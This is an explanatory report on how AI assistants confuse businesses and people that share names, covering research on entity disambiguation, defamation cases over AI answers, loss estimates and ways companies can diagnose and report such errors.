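When an assistant doesn't search, it relies on how well its model learned in training to keep similar names apart. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) looked for this separation inside five models: GPT-2, Llama-3, Mistral and two sizes of Llama-2. A model converts each word of a text into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer to take account of the surrounding words. The researchers checked whether the lists for mentions of one entity were closer to each other than to the lists for other entities.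 A score of 1 would mean complete separation.

The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that can refer to several entities. In Llama-2's first layer, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together, but eight layers later the context had clearly separated them. A name on its own therefore gives a model much less information about which entity is meant.

Scores were 0.66 to 0.8 when one entity had several different names, although the researchers caution that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. They also asked Llama-2 about the founding and headquarters of organisations, using each organisation's different names, to see how the name affected the answers. For 20 organisations with similar names, the most common answer accounted for 71% of replies on average. For 20 with very different names, it accounted for 39%. The test measured consistency, not accuracy,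 so some consistent answers may have been wrong. Answers may also be inconsistent for a plumber who trades under one name and registers under another.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports a larger experiment that extracted GPT-5.1's stored knowledge as a list of facts. The researchers asked the model for facts about one person, then about everything those facts mentioned, and so on until they had 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities. About 132,000 of the entities, or 8%, shared a name with at least one other. "Faculty of Law" referred to more than 300 university departments. Earlier projects of this kind often identified entities by name alone, which would merge all of these departments into one.

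The researchers instead gave a model the fact in which each name appeared, along with short descriptions of the entities already on the list. From the fact that the actor Mathieu Amalric had a notable work called "Munich", for example, the model could identify "Munich" as the film and not the city. In a hand check of 100 cases where the model had matched a name to an existing entity of the same name, 98 were right. All 100 of the pairs it had kept apart were different entities. A single related fact is therefore often enough to tell namesakes apart, at least when they are as different as a film and a city, but two plumbing businesses would be harder to distinguish.

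### Choosing wrongly despite having the facts

A model may be able to state the facts that distinguish two entities and still choose the wrong one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this, called TrapQA, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They collected Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and kept the most similar 0.01% of all possible pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. Removing faulty items left 2,925 questions.

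One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked whether each man had won the prize. These questions, called probes, test whether the model can supply the deciding facts when asked for them directly.

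The models could not search the web. In the main test, they were given the two names and the description. A second version added both scientists' profiles.

| Model and setting | Wrong with names only | Wrong with both profiles | Both probes right | Wrong when both probes were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 76.34% | 18.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 86.26% | 2.62% |
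| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 59.52% | 34.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 79.28% | 6.04% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 97.13% | 2.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 97.74% | 2.59% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 85.54% | 7.91% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 87.04% | 6.25% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so DeepSeek without reasoning did only moderately better than chance. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, helped GPT-5.2 slightly and didn't help Gemini. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

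The last column supports the researchers' main claim that many errors come from failing to use available facts. Claude at low thinking chose the wrong scientist in 19% of the cases where it had answered both probes correctly, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Across the eight settings, this share of errors ranged from 36% to 80%.

These shares are probably too high, because the probes are yes-or-no questions. A model that has one fact and guesses the other will get both right half the time. GPT-5.2 at high thinking got exactly one probe right on 362 questions. If all of those were failed guesses, about as many other guesses would have succeeded. If the error rate on those lucky guesses was also 37%, as it was on the failed ones, they would account for about 133 of the 159 errors that GPT-5.2 made with both probes right. By the same worst-case calculation, lucky guesses would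 account for only 16 of the 57 such errors that Gemini made at low thinking, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

The error rate also depended on which fact the model was missing. In all eight settings, it was higher when the model failed the probe about the wrong candidate than when it failed the probe about the right one. For GPT-5.2 at high thinking, the rates were 46% and 32%, respectively. If the same is true of companies, an assistant needs information about the Leeds plumber and also information that rules out the Darlington merchant, such as the fact that it doesn't fit boilers.

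The models also tended to fail on the same questions. At least one of the eight settings failed on 1,489 of the 2,925 questions, compared with about 2,050 if the errors had been independent. All eight settings failed on the same ten questions, and independent errors would almost never have produced even one such question. Part of this overlap comes from testing each model family twice, but the overlap is further evidence that a second assistant is an imperfect check on the first.

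Six settings produced no errors when both profiles were available. Retrieval should therefore help a great deal if it finds good pages about both candidates, though the Moderna question shows that it may not find them.

### The shortcut theorem

Hu, Tong and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation for these errors. Their simplest example is a person who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too, because short distances are usually associated with walking in text. The researchers call such a common association a shortcut.

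In their theory, a prompt *z* activates two paths. Each path consists of a *key*, which is a feature of the prompt such as a candidate's name, and a *task*, which is the information the model retrieves in connection with it. One path leads to the right answer *y*ᵣ and the other, the shortcut, to the wrong answer *y*ₛ. Let πᵣ and πₛ be how frequently each path occurs in the training text, and let *c*ᵣ and *c*ₛ be the probability that each path produces its own answer once the model follows it. In this notation, the theorem is:

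P(*y*ₛ | *z*) / P(*y*ᵣ | *z*) ≳ (πₛ / πᵣ) × (*c*ₛ / *c*ᵣ) ≳ 1

The left side is the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's, and ≳ means "greater than or roughly equal to". If the shortcut appears nine times as often in training and both paths are equally reliable, the wrong answer is about nine times as probable.

The theorem assumes that only the two candidates matter and that the wording of the prompt doesn't favour either one. It makes the same two assumptions about the information the model could retrieve for each candidate. It also assumes that neither path is likely to produce the other's answer, and that the shortcut is at least as reliable as the correct path, so *c*ₛ ≥ *c*ᵣ. The shortcut is, by definition, the more frequent path. Much of the conclusion therefore follows directly from the assumptions and this definition, because if nothing in the prompt can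 favour the rarer candidate, the model will choose the more common one.

The theorem excludes clues such as "in Leeds" that a customer might add to a prompt. The researchers give an extension that allows for them by letting the prompt multiply the weight of each path by any factor between 1/*B* and *B*. The best possible clue multiplies the right path by *B* and divides the shortcut by *B*, a total advantage of *B*². The shortcut still wins if it is more than *B*² times as frequent and at least as reliable. With a *B* of 5, a namesake with more than 25 times the weight would win whatever the customer typed.

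Hu, Tong and colleagues couldn't inspect the training text of commercial models or observe which path a model followed. TrapQA's results fit the theory but don't show that frequency caused the errors.

### An illustration with two Northgates

Suppose a national firm called Northgate has 9,900 mentions in a model's training text and a local firm in Leeds with the same name has 100 (both numbers are invented). If the model's starting probabilities match each firm's share of the mentions, a question that gives the name "Northgate" with no other clue has a 1% chance of leading to the local firm.

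Now the customer adds "in Leeds". Suppose a question meant for the local firm would include that clue with a probability of 0.6, and one meant for the national firm with a probability of 0.01. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each firm's mentions by the probability of the clue:

P(local firm | "in Leeds") = (100 × 0.6) / (100 × 0.6 + 9,900 × 0.01) = 60 / 159 ≈ 38%

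The clue is 60 times as likely for the local firm, but the national firm has 99 times as many mentions, so the national firm is still the better guess. This result depends heavily on how strongly the national firm is associated with Leeds.

| Probability of the clue for the national firm | Chance that the model settles on the local firm |
|---|---|
| 0.05, perhaps because it has a large branch in Leeds | 11% |
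| 0.01 | 38% |
| About 0.006 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 86% |

If the customer adds a second, independent clue that is ten times as likely for the local firm, such as the owner's name, the 38% rises to 86%.

When the correct firm has a 38% chance, the share of right answers depends on how the assistant picks. It would be wrong every time if it always picked the more likely firm, and wrong on 62% of runs if it picked in proportion to the probabilities.

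One result from TrapQA counts against this account. Hu, Tong and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia article. In all eight settings, models failed less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if raw frequency drove the errors. At low thinking, Claude's error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when not. The researchers conclude that models are misled by associations between a person and a particular award, institution or role, rather than by a general preference for famous names.

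However, the scientists in each pair had different names, which could explain the result. A model has more facts about Einstein than about a lesser-known physicist, which makes Einstein easier to rule out. When two firms are both called Northgate, the name itself suggests the better-known one, and the model may overlook the other. The calculation remains plausible for namesakes, but TrapQA doesn't support it, and nobody has tested it on companies.

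### When an assistant has nothing on a company

Forrester goes further in a September 2026 Search Engine Journal article, claiming that when AI has no information about a company, it describes a different one with full confidence. The experiments support the part about confidence fairly well. When Hu, Tong and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence, GPT-5.2 at low thinking averaged 84 out of 100 for wrong answers and 91 for right ones. DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 for both, so a customer couldn't have used its ratings to pick out its errors.

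An assistant can describe the wrong entity even when it has plenty of information about the right one, as the models in AmbigDocs did when given the correct pages. A company that publishes more about itself may therefore still be confused with another. An assistant without useful information can also decline to answer instead of substituting another company. Amin's similarity-search system often retrieved passages about the wrong companies, but it refused to answer on 39 of 60 attempts and gave no answer that Amin classified as a falsehood. Its instructions required the model to answer only from the passages and never guess at relationships, and a consumer assistant may have looser instructions. TrapQA can't show whether models would decline, because it made them choose between two names without an "I don't know" option.

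Forrester's claim is most plausible for a firm with a better-known namesake. A model with no information about any Northgate Plumbing has some reason to decline, but one with plenty of information about the merchant in Darlington may answer because the name is familiar. This is conjecture, but something similar happened in Amin's study. When Amin added a sentence to the instructions explaining how the database stored company names, the system that wrote database queries began to answer some of the harder questions it had previously refused, and its false answers rose to six. The added sentence made the system more likely to answer but no better at telling the three Lozanos apart.

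### From scientists and Wikipedia names to companies

The error rates in these experiments are not estimates of how often assistants confuse companies. TrapQA's error rates of 2.50% to 37.23% come from pairs that the researchers selected for their similarity, and AmbigDocs and the biography test used only names shared by more than one entity. LLM Listed's sample presumably included many companies with distinctive names. An error rate of 20% among companies that share a name would be compatible with a much lower rate among companies in general.

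Wikipedia article titles often contain a label that makes namesakes easier to tell apart, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", and the models in both 2024 experiments could see these titles. The home page of a plumber called Northgate has no such label to distinguish it from the page of another Northgate. Everyone in TrapQA has a Wikipedia article, and Sakata and colleagues left out any entity with fewer than five mentions in their data, which might exclude most small businesses. Their method also can't detect a confusion between two entities unless both are in the data.

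Scientists' biographies are also more stable than company facts. Northgate Plumbing, for example, changed owners in 2024, and a model might treat the old and new descriptions as belonging to two firms or blend them into one description. The main finding extends beyond scientists to some degree. In a further set of 1,500 TrapQA questions, none of them about companies, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of those about athletes, 10% of those about musicians and 17% of those about buildings.

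Live assistants could make these errors less or more often than the models in the tests. They can search, ask the customer which Northgate he or she means, or use the customer's location, and any of these could prevent an error that TrapQA would record. But they have to find the right pages among millions, without the guarantee that AmbigDocs provided. The successors to the models in TrapQA probably make fewer of these errors, although the improvement may be smaller for little-known companies.

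A closer test would be easy to set up in Britain. Researchers could take pairs of companies with nearly identical names from the Companies House register and ask live assistants about each, with and without naming its town and with and without web search. They could tell the firms apart by company number and use counts of web pages about each to test whether the better-known firm displaces the other in the answers.

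## Court cases and surveys: what harm has been shown

A court case can establish that a particular error happened, and sometimes what it cost, but not how often such errors occur. Companies sue over the worst answers they find, usually ones that accuse them of dishonesty. If an assistant tells a customer that Northgate Plumbing, a Leeds firm that repairs boilers, sells pipes to the trade, the firm may lose a repair job, but it would struggle to show that the answer damaged its reputation. The most ordinary mix-ups may therefore never reach court.

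### Google and the Munich publishers

Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled on 28 May that Google was liable for false AI Overviews about two related companies. One is a publishing house with 12 brands, which customers know as Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

On 20 January 2026, a search for "Verlagshaus24" and "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", produced an Overview that began by confirming the suspicion. Another search six days later gave a similar result. The Overviews linked the publishers to other companies and accused them of trapping customers in subscriptions. One also accused the parent company, which publishes history books, of billing people for "business listings" and "Premium Gold Packages". Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and didn't mention the publishers.

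The German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), gives the court's reasons for each statement that the publishers wanted it to ban.

| Statement about the publishers | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They run scams or use dubious business practices | Yes | This was an opinion that rested mainly on a false link to other companies |
| They have links to those companies | Yes | A sworn statement denied any link, and Google offered no substantial reply |
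| They lure customers into subscriptions without the customers' knowledge | Yes | The customer reviews that Google produced complained about service, not about unwitting subscriptions |
| The parent company bills people for listings on the basis of phone calls that never happened | Yes | The claim came from the law firm's article about another business |
| They demand payment from customers who have paid, often change names, withhold paid digital content and ignore enquiries | Yes | Google did not show that these claims were true |
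| They work with a debt collection company | No | The publishers did not show that this was false |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | No | Neither Overview contained this statement |

Google clearly attributed another business's conduct to the publishers in the claim about phone calls and listings. The origin of the claims in the fifth row is less certain. Google had submitted reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name and web address. The court gave these little weight because nobody had verified them, and it required Google to support such damaging claims. It did not find that the publishers' customer service was good.

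The Overviews were therefore merged answers. They named the right publisher but attributed another business's conduct to it, possibly alongside real complaints about the publisher. The published judgment leaves out most of the other companies' names, so it is unclear whether a similar name caused the mix-up. A later Overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts. Google's system could evidently tell the two apart, as GPT-4 often could in the AmbigDocs test, but it hadn't done so in January.

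German courts had previously treated search engines as indirect contributors to other people's statements, liable only after someone reported an obvious violation to them. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich court held Google directly liable because an Overview composes an answer instead of listing links. The Overview's wording and structure were new, and some of its claims did not appear on any of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google controls the system and could compare an Overview with its sources.

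Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a complete answer with no sign of unreliability gives readers no reason to check, and compared such readers to people who read only the front page of a magazine. It added that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the law firm had written nothing about them. This problem is common when an AI confuses two companies, because the page behind the false answer may be accurate about the company it describes, which leaves its author with nothing to correct.

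The court issued an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awarded no damages. At this stage the publishers only had to make their facts credible, a lower standard than full proof. The court found that the accusations could seriously damage the publishers' business reputation, but it did not examine whether they had lost customers.

Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. It also said, in a statement quoted by Security Management, that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews provide accurate information. That could be true without helping the publishers, because a rare error can harm a company as much as a common one. There appears to have been no decision on an appeal by early December 2026. Vetrugno notes that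 the lower court in a separate case from Hamm has allowed an appeal, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the wider question in that case.

### Wolf River Electric

*LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) is a complaint by Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota. No court is known to have ruled on whether the complaint's allegations are true. Wolf River alleges that its employees discovered in September 2024 that Google was telling users about a lawsuit against the company. According to Google's AI Overview, Minnesota's attorney general had accused Wolf River of misleading customers about savings, pressuring them and hiding fees. Another answer dated the lawsuit to 2022 and named "other solar companies" as defendants too. A third included Wolf River in a group of solar lenders, although the company doesn't lend money.

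The attorney general sued a group of solar companies and lenders in 2022, but Wolf River was not one of them. The first Overview cited four web pages. Wolf River alleges that two of them, the attorney general's announcement and a local news article about the lawsuit, do not mention the company. It does not allege this about the other two, a customer review and a newspaper article about hidden solar fees.

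This looks like another merged answer. The lawsuit was real, so Google's system hadn't invented the whole story. The defendants had names such as Brio Energy and Avolta Power, which are nothing like Wolf River Electric, so a shared name doesn't explain the error. Most likely, the system combined pages about Wolf River with pages about a lawsuit in the same industry and wrongly added Wolf River to the defendants. Amin's similarity search had a related weakness with the question about Moderna.

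Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025), a legal news report, says Google's AI named Wolf River as a defendant in an action against several others. Wolf River calls the claims fabricated. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the lawsuit against Wolf River never existed but its details apparently came from a real one. If an answer correctly describes Wolf River as a solar contractor but adds somebody else's lawsuit, an auditor might not count it as confusing the company "with a different business", the category behind LLM Listed's 5%.

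Wolf River has unusually specific evidence of lost business. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed more cancelled contracts than usual and asked the former customers why. They said they had learned from Google about a settlement with the attorney general. The complaint lists $388,000 in terminated contracts. One customer ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the claims were false, according to the passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). If that is accurate, a correction can come too late even when it comes directly from the firm.

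Wolf River is seeking far larger sums. It told Google in March 2025 that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and by June it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The terminated contracts come to about 1.6% of the $24.7 million. Most of the rest would have to be lost sales to people who never signed a contract, and their reasons for not signing are much harder to prove. Solar sales can also fall because interest rates rise or subsidies change, so a court would have to separate those effects from any that Google caused.

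Google moved the case to a federal court in June 2025. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. That ruling concerned procedure only. *Defamation in the AI Era*, published by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in February 2026, described the case as still in its pre-trial phase, and no later ruling appears to be public.

Google told the New York Times that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But the newspaper reported that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" was still returning the false claim about a lawsuit more than a year after Wolf River first noticed it. Wolf River's chief executive alleged that competitors were by then mentioning the claim to potential clients, and had also found Reddit posts that repeated it. Assistants often use Reddit as a source, so such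 posts could help an error persist after the original answer has gone.

In Munich and Minnesota, the false answers appeared when somebody searched for the company's name with an accusation such as "scam" or "lawsuit". Google's search box also suggested those words. Google did not dispute this in Munich, and Wolf River alleges it in Minnesota. The audits of live assistants mostly used neutral questions, such as what a company does or where it is, and would probably have missed both errors. Auditors could also ask questions such as "Is Northgate Plumbing a scam?" Few customers ask this, but those who do are probably close to deciding whether to trust the firm.

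### The same errors about people

Lawsuits by individuals show that similar names can be enough to combine two identities. According to Quinn Emanuel, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, produced a summary that began with Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The prison sentence belonged to Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist whose first name is spelled slightly differently. The educator sued in 2023, but in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so there may never be a published decision about Microsoft's liability.

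Of these cases, the one about the two Battles is most like a mix-up between two firms called Northgate. Northgate Plumbing in Leeds could be harmed in the same way if a summary described its boiler repairs and then added, "However, the company went into liquidation in 2023", when it was a Northgate in Exeter that had gone into liquidation.

James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television drama *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's Overviews in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, doesn't identify whose details Google attached to him. Keene's name isn't the obvious cause of the error. *Black Bird* follows his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, so Google may have combined two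 men who appear in the same story. If so, the error, like Wolf River's, came from pages about a shared subject.

Keene alleges that Google apologised privately but kept publishing false statements until late September 2026. Some of the later statements, such as "former drug-dealing kingpin", may exaggerate his own past rather than describe someone else. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. The judge has not decided whether Google is liable. Google pointed to a disclaimer that AI may make mistakes, but the court found that the parties disputed whether the disclaimer had appeared.

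One American case did end in a judgment relevant to companies. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about accuracy and established within about 90 minutes that the claim was false. Walters also testified that he had suffered no actual damage. A company in a similar position would need a customer who believed the answer and preferably a record of its losses, both of which Wolf River alleges it has.

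The Georgia ruling leaves much undecided. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court allowed an activist's suit over Google's chatbots to go ahead (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026), but the judge left its novel questions about AI for later (Claims Journal, 2026). Under American law, a public figure such as Keene has to prove that Google knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private company such as Wolf River would probably need to prove only negligence.

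### Who asks, who checks and who gets the blame

These cases show that customers can act on false answers, but estimating the total harm would take representative data on how many people ask assistants about businesses and what they do with the answers. Even the number who ask is hard to measure. Google's Overviews appear above ordinary search results whether or not the user wanted an AI answer, so somebody who searches for "Northgate Plumbing reviews" and reads the summary may sincerely tell a pollster that they have never used AI to choose a business. A survey about using AI for shopping in general overcounts, because it includes people who compared laptops but never asked about a local firm.

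A better survey would ask people about the last business they hired, show them pictures of an Overview and a chatbot, and ask whether they had seen either before deciding. It should also separate people who asked for a recommendation from those who were checking a name they already had. Northgate can lose the first group if an AI answer leaves it out, and both groups if the answer confuses it with another company.

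People probably overstate how often they check answers, since most of us would like to seem careful. Neither court measured what share of customers open the sources. The Munich judges reasoned about what a typical reader would do, and the Georgia judge considered one journalist who already knew that ChatGPT made things up.

Opening a source also might not help. A customer who followed the link in the Munich Overview would have found a real law firm's warning about a real billing practice. A hurried reader could easily have taken the article as confirmation without noticing that it was about somebody else. Researchers could test this by giving participants a confused answer with working links, then recording how many open a link and how many of those spot the mistake. If a survey only asked "Do you check AI answers?", a customer who opened the article and was still fooled would be counted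 as a careful user.

AdExchanger reports data from Storyblok in which 21% of consumers would hold a brand responsible for an AI system's false answer about it, even when the error hadn't come from the brand's own pages. Storyblok sells software for managing website content, so it benefits when companies worry about their information online. AdExchanger mentions the figure in an article about another vendor's accuracy tool and gives no sample size, country or question wording. We also can't tell whether the other 79% would blame the AI developer, nobody, or several parties.

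Even a reliable figure for blame would be a poor guide to lost sales, because customers can blame somebody for an error only if they discover it. Someone who reads that Northgate sells pipes to the trade, believes it and calls another plumber has no reason to blame anyone. Wolf River's former customers apparently left because they believed the accusation, or at least weren't sure it was false, not because they blamed the company for Google's mistake.

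### Do firms lose customers without knowing it?

LLM Listed claims that firms unknowingly lose customers because of false AI answers. None of the figures in its August release measures sales or customers, so the claim doesn't follow from the study. The claim also suits an agency that sells monitoring, because a business can't disprove it by pointing out that nobody has complained.

The loss depends on several quantities multiplied together. The values below for Northgate Plumbing are invented, except the error rate, which comes from the rough range of 1% to 4% the audits suggest for small firms.

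| Quantity | Example | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| People who would otherwise hire Northgate in a year | 400 | Northgate's own records, roughly |
| Share who see an AI answer about it first | 25% | A survey, or the developers' usage records |
| Share of those answers that describe the wrong firm | 3% | An audit |
| Share of misinformed people who believe the answer | 60% | An experiment |
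| Share of believers who go elsewhere | 50% | An experiment, or interviews with lost customers |

The result is 400 × 0.25 × 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, or about one lost customer a year. But errors probably affect some firms much more than others. If assistants described the wrong Northgate in 90% of answers, the same calculation would give 27 lost customers a year.

Northgate might not notice even the larger loss. If customers arrive independently of one another, a firm that expects 400 a year will typically get about 20 more or fewer by chance, because the standard deviation of such a count is the square root of its average. A shortfall of 27 is only slightly larger, and a mild winter could reduce demand for boiler repairs by more. A customer who never calls also leaves no trace in Northgate's phone records or on its website. The "without knowing it" part of LLM Listed's claim is therefore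 plausible.

Wolf River's account is the best evidence in these cases that such losses happen. If its allegations are true, it was losing customers and learned why only by asking them. Those customers had already signed contracts, so the company knew who had left, but it had no record of people who read the Overview and never got in touch.

AdExchanger reports weaker evidence from WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables. Profound's FactCheck tool flagged problems in 7.9% of the AI responses that cited the brand, including comparisons between rivals' new devices and WHOOP's old ones. Such a comparison could plausibly lose WHOOP a sale. A WHOOP employee said false claims like these had been "completely invisible" before. This is a customer's endorsement of Profound's product, and it doesn't show that WHOOP lost any sales.

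Several kinds of study could test the claim properly. Assistants' developers could compare what users did after accurate and inaccurate answers about a business, although few users buy services such as boiler repairs in the chat itself. Independent researchers could show people either a correct or a confused description of a plumber, chosen at random, and record how many choose to call. This would measure the effect of the error directly, though participants would have less at stake than customers who need a real repair. Researchers could also track the number of enquiries firms receive before and after an assistant stops confusing them with a namesake, and compare the change with that at similar firms whose descriptions stayed the same.

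A study of this kind should count gains as well as losses. A homeowner who gives up on one plumber because of a false AI answer still needs the boiler repaired and will probably hire another. Some firms must therefore be gaining customers because of AI errors, and they are even less likely to find out why than the firms that lose them.

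## Tests of whether a wrong description can be corrected

A company can't edit an assistant's answer directly, but it can change the web pages that the assistant reads or ask the developer to intervene. Seer Interactive, the agency that audited its own brand, has published the most detailed account of trying to correct an answer by changing web pages.

### The turnover claim about Seer Interactive

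Seer Interactive's *How LLMs Amplify Brand Misconceptions & How to Address Them With GEO* reports that the phrase "high account manager turnover" appeared 67 times over three months in answers to the questions that the agency tracks about itself. The source was one old client review copied across five review sites. On three of them it was the only review of Seer, so an assistant that fetched several of these pages would find what looked like complaints from several clients.

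Assistants cited pages carrying the review in 38% of 1,152 answers, or about 438. Even if all 67 mentions of the phrase came from those answers, only about 15% of them would have repeated the complaint in those words.

Seer Interactive published a blog post giving its staff retention rate, 79.2% over the previous 12 months, and explaining what it does to keep people. It also asked clients for public reviews for the first time, and a few wrote them. According to Seer's *GEO Experiment* (2026), Perplexity cited the post the same day, and after two citations the assistants stopped mentioning high turnover. By February, Perplexity had changed how it chose its sources and had almost stopped citing the post. The turnover claim didn't return, but the retention rate disappeared from answers until Seer updated and republished the post. Seer concedes that a single blog post is "not a durable fix".

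According to Seer, the 79.2% figure appeared nowhere else on the web, so an assistant that repeated it had almost certainly got it from Seer. A company can therefore get a new fact into at least one assistant's answers within a day.

The evidence that the post made the old claim disappear is weaker. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews also stopped mentioning turnover, although neither had cited the post. They may have used it without citing it, the new client reviews may have helped, or something unrelated may have changed. Seer didn't track a comparison group, such as agencies with a similar bad review that took no action, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

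The speed of the change is also less impressive than it looks. Sixty-seven mentions in three months is about five a week. If they arrived at random, nearly half of all days would have none, but fewer than 1% of weeks would. Several months without a mention would be a real change, whatever the cause, but Seer doesn't publish the counts for the period after the post.

It is also unclear whether the claim was false. Wil Reynolds, Seer's founder, admits he had no turnover figures when the claim surfaced, and the 79.2% covers all staff, not just account managers. Seer made an old complaint less prominent, which is different from correcting an assistant that has mistaken one company for another.

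Seer Interactive's *AI Optimization Test* also had no comparison group. Several models kept describing the agency as "remote first", a phrase from the footer of its website. Seer changed the footer, and ChatGPT's description changed to match within 36 hours.

### How long a repair takes

Seer Interactive also estimates how long companies should expect to wait, depending on what caused the error:

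| Cause | Repair | Seer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant fetched a stale page | Update the page, or ask its owner to | Days to weeks |
| The assistant misread the company's own page | Make the wording more explicit | Days to weeks |
| The model learned the error in training | Publish better information and wait for a new model | Months or more |

Seer doesn't report how many errors of each kind it repaired or how long each repair took, so these estimates shouldn't be read as measurements. Its own case doesn't fit the estimates well, because Seer classes the turnover claim as a narrative from training data yet says the claim disappeared soon after the blog post. A blog post can't change a trained model that quickly, so the assistants were probably getting the claim through retrieval.

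Updating a stale page doesn't always correct the answers within weeks. In *Inaccurate Information in Search GPT results*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes updating the pages that ChatGPT seemed to be using for local businesses' details and seeing no change in the answers. This is one person's anecdote, but Seer's estimates also rest on one company's experience.

Seer's list does not include identity confusion. If ChatGPT describes Northgate Plumbing using the website of the merchant in Darlington, that website may be current and accurate, and ChatGPT may have understood it correctly. Updating the website would not correct the description, so a company needs to identify the kind of error before trying to fix it.

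### Telling an identity confusion from an outdated fact

Anna Cole, Northgate's owner, could find out in five steps:

1. Write a reference record with the firm's registered name and number, trading name, address, phone number, owner and main services. Add the previous details and the dates they changed. Insites advises checking whether the Google Business Profile is itself out of date before blaming the assistant.
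2. Ask about the firm by name alone: "What does Northgate Plumbing do, where is it and who owns it?" Repeat this seven times, each in a new conversation with web search on.
3. Ask the same question about "Northgate Plumbing, the boiler firm in Leeds", also seven times.
4. Open every cited page, and note which business it describes and when somebody last updated it.
5. Compare each wrong detail with the record. Tom Reed did own this firm until 2024, so his name is an outdated fact. The firm never had a warehouse in Darlington, but another Northgate does, so that detail points to an identity confusion or a merged answer.

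She shouldn't run the test only from Leeds or from her usual account, since ChatGPT's searches can depend on the user's location and, as OpenAI notes, on saved memories.

The repeats matter because small differences are often due to chance. If two of the seven name-only answers are wrong and all seven of the fuller ones are right, chance alone would put both errors in the name-only group about 23% of the time. If five of the name-only answers are wrong and all of the fuller ones are right, chance alone would put all five errors there about 1% of the time.

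| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong firm by name alone, right firm with place and trade | The name is ambiguous, and the extra clues settle it | Put the town, trade and company number beside the name on the website and in profiles |
| Wrong firm both ways, citing the other firm's pages | The search isn't finding the right firm's site | Check that the site lets the assistants' crawlers in, then report the answer |
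| Details of both firms in one answer | The model merged two sets of pages | State on the website that the firms are unconnected, and report the answer |
| Right firm, old detail, citing an old page | Outdated source | Correct that page or ask its owner to |
| Right firm, wrong detail, citing a page that is correct | Misread page | Reword the page |
| Wrong without search, right with it | Stored knowledge | Report it, and test again when the developer releases a new model |

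Nobody appears to have tested the first three repairs on companies that share a name. They are reasonable, but the assistant may still describe a better-known company with the same name, especially if the customer asks by name alone.

### Asking the developers to correct an answer

All the main developers accept reports of wrong answers, but none of them promises to correct one.

OpenAI lets users report a ChatGPT answer through the thumbs-down button or a web form. Its Model Quality team may review reported websites, and may apply filters to stop ChatGPT relying on unreliable ones. This could help with a page of invented accusations, but it is the wrong remedy when ChatGPT confuses two honest plumbing businesses, because each business's website is a good source about that business. The form is also meant for content that may break OpenAI's terms or the law, and an ordinary confusion may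 do neither.

Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* directs users to a thumbs-down button and an email address, and advises them to check the cited sources. Gomez's *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, written for Perplexity, asks users to click a flag icon, open a support ticket or send an email, and to include the query's URL, the error and the expected result.

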